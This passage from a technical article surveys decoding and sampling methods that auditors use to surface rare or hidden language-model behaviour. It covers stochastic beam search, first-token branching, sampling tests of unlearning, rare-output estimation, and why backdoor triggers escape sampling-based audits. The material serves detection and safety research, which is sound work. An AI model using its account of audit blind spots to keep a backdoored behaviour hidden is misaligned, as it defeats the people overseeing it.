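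Reaching an improbable opening still takes many groups. At λ = 0.5, a token one-eightieth as probable as the top token becomes the better choice only after nine groups have chosen the top one. The beam also returns only B texts, however varied they are, so finding one of 50,000 wordings still depends on luck.

### Sampling without repeats

Stochastic beam search keeps the structure of beam search but makes the selection random. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) starts from a known property of Gumbel noise, which is −log(−log U) for a random number U between 0 and 1. If a program adds independent Gumbel noise to the log-likelihood of every complete continuation and takes the k highest totals, it draws a random sample of k different continuations. Each draw follows the model's probabilities, rescaled to exclude the texts already drawn.

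Adding noise to every possible text is impossible, so the search works down from the start. It gives each partial continuation a noisy score that equals the highest noisy score of any complete text beginning with it. One step then runs as follows:

1. For each extension of a partial continuation, the program adds fresh Gumbel noise to the extension's log-likelihood, which gives a provisional score g.
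2. It adjusts these scores so that the best extension has exactly the score s of the partial continuation it came from. If z is the highest provisional score among the extensions, the adjusted score is −log(e⁻ˢ − e⁻ᶻ + e⁻ᵍ).
3. It ranks the adjusted scores of all extensions together and keeps the k highest.

Without the noise, this is ordinary beam search. The adjustment matters most for text with an improbable opening. Because the best extension inherits the score, one high noise draw can keep such a text in the beam until the probabilities of its rivals fall. If the program drew new noise at every step without the adjustment, the text would need a high draw each time. Apart from the ranking, the computation is about the same as for k ordinary samples.

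Stochastic beam search needs far fewer samples than ordinary sampling when one harmless answer dominates. Suppose a model gives the same refusal 90% of the time, an unwanted behaviour 1% of the time, and other answers 9% of the time, with both the behaviour and the other answers spread over many wordings. Ordinary sampling needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, and about 270 of them return the refusal. Stochastic beam search can return the refusal only once, so it needs only 30 different continuations for the same chance. If the harmless answers are varied, ordinary samples rarely repeat, and stochastic beam search has little advantage.

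### Varying only the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, used a simpler method to get varied continuations. They gave models a question followed by "A:", took the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each. When the question was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, greedy decoding with Google's PaLM 2 Large gave the wrong answer, "odd". Continuing from the fourth most probable first token gave the correct answer, "1964, an even year".

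They compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 6.7% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 7.5% |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% |
| Most common answer in 10 samples | 12.9% |
| Ten first tokens, each continued greedily | 25.1% |

For the last method, Wang and Zhou chose among ten answers by the model's confidence in the final answer, defined as the average gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. On 100 of the problems, PaLM 2 Large answered 44% correctly with greedy decoding. Selecting the most likely of the ten continuations lowered this to 37%, while selecting by confidence raised it to 72%. Likelihood was therefore a poor way to pick out the worked solutions that were among the ten continuations.

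Sampling did badly because the model is very likely to open with a direct answer, so most samples begin alike. If a line of reasoning starts with a token of probability 0.01, sampling needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of choosing it. Branching needs one greedy run if that token is among those it tries. The start tokens in a backdoor search work the same way at the beginning of a text.

The experiment measures accuracy on problems with known answers, so it doesn't show how often branching would expose a hidden behaviour. Branching also follows only one path after each first token, so it can miss a behaviour that depends on a later token. Wang and Zhou found that branching later was less useful for mathematics, because the model seldom recovered after starting with a wrong number, but that it could work for the birth-year questions.

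### Unlearned information that returns under sampling

Unlearning is additional training that aims to remove particular information from a model. Researchers usually test it by asking about the information and decoding greedily. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn drew random samples instead. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but random sampling produced correct answers.

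For each question, Scholten and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the probability that the next sample contains the answer. If S of n samples contain it, the bound is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S, and it holds with probability at least 1 − α. The bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the Harry Potter questions. This doesn't mean that the model gave the answer in 10% of samples, because the bound also depends on the number of samples. When no sample contains the answer, the bound at 95% confidence is just above 10% for 28 samples and 0.3% for 1,024.

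They also drew 1,024 answers to a single question from TOFU, a test set about 200 invented authors. Unlearning methods with identical greedy scores produced very different distributions of answers. For two of the methods, the average score of the sampled answers across the TOFU questions matched the greedy score. Greedy decoding therefore showed how much these methods' answers typically revealed, but did not show how much more some individual answers revealed.

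*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how the risk grows with repeated attempts. Its metric is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. In the TOFU test, an answer scores 1 if it implies the true answer and 0 otherwise, so the metric is the chance of at least one leak, averaged over the questions. If a single sample leaks 2% of the time, 128 samples include a leak 92% of the time. The researchers drew 200 answers per question from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. In the table, NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

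| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

The last row shows that not every correct answer is a leak. The retrained model never saw the authors, yet on average at least one of its 128 attempts was correct for 62% of the questions. Some answers, such as an author's field of study, are easy to guess with enough tries. The difference from this model is therefore a better measure of how much of the data remains. For NPO, the difference is 0.04 with one sample and 0.12 with 128, compared with 0.12 and 0.26 before unlearning. NPO therefore left traces of the data, and repeated sampling made them easier to detect.

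BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model in all three columns, so guessing could account for its apparent leaks on this test. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, which seems too strong for this case. RULE repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and trains against leaked answers. It scored far below the retrained model, so it apparently suppresses even answers that a model without the data would sometimes guess.

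The leaks often begin with a token that greedy decoding would never choose. In one example, the answer starts with the digit "1", which has a low probability, but once sampling has chosen it, the tokens that follow have high probability. A narrow beam would probably prune such an opening.

The sampling settings matter for the same reason. When Reisizadeh and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.2, the leak rate on TOFU barely rose with more samples, even at a temperature of 1. At that setting, there is often only one token to choose from, so sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding. An auditor should therefore sample from the full distribution, whatever settings the deployed product uses.

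A newer benchmark from other researchers, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), also includes sampling among its tests for recovering unlearned information. But Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that some supposedly erased personal data remained in the model as text with such low probability that neither likelihood search nor a realistic number of samples would find it.

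### Behaviours too rare to sample

An auditor needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour whose total probability is p. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that is about three million samples. Below some probability, the auditor can only estimate how often the behaviour would occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a particular token becomes a model's top choice. The models were small, with one to four layers. They decoded greedily, and the randomness came from the inputs. The tokens tested become the top choice on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could use 65,536 model evaluations, and the researchers obtained the true rates from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

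Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the altered distribution, each occurrence counts one-thousandth as much. Activation extrapolation needs no examples of the output. One version splits the model's internal state just before the output layer into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each input with the second part from every input. This version assumes the two parts are independent, and it gets 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 inputs.

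Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But Wu and Hilton expect importance sampling to fail when inputs that cause the output are hard to find, as with a well-hidden trigger. Activation extrapolation might still give a useful estimate in that case, though it would not identify the trigger or the response.

Two later papers extend this work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a billion. According to the paper, the earlier error measure is also undefined for an estimate of zero, and Wu and Hilton's correction for this requires known true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Tail Risks in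 Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. The method steers the model towards harmful answers, samples from the steered version and corrects the estimate for the steering.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict the worst case among many more queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to predict the highest score in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

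An elicitation probability can cover every wording of a behaviour, but measuring it that way requires repeated sampling. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore used the probability of one specific text or keyword, which takes a single run of the model but only works if the researcher already knows what to look for.

### When the trigger is missing

All of these methods describe the model's behaviour on a particular set of inputs. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only fixed inputs, and Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. A backdoor can break that assumption. If the behaviour always appears with the trigger and never without it, queries that lack the trigger contain no early sign to extrapolate from.

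Taking more samples from a prompt without the trigger doesn't help. After a million clean answers to one prompt, the auditor can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about three in a million answers to that prompt, but this bound doesn't apply once the trigger is added. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, guessing it is infeasible because there are far too many strings to try.

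Decoding can reveal a behaviour that depends on a trigger only when the model is reasonably likely to write the trigger itself from one of the chosen starts. Otherwise, an auditor may still find a fixed response by searching for its opening, as BAIT does. If the response has no fixed wording either, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model's output, such as its training data or weights.
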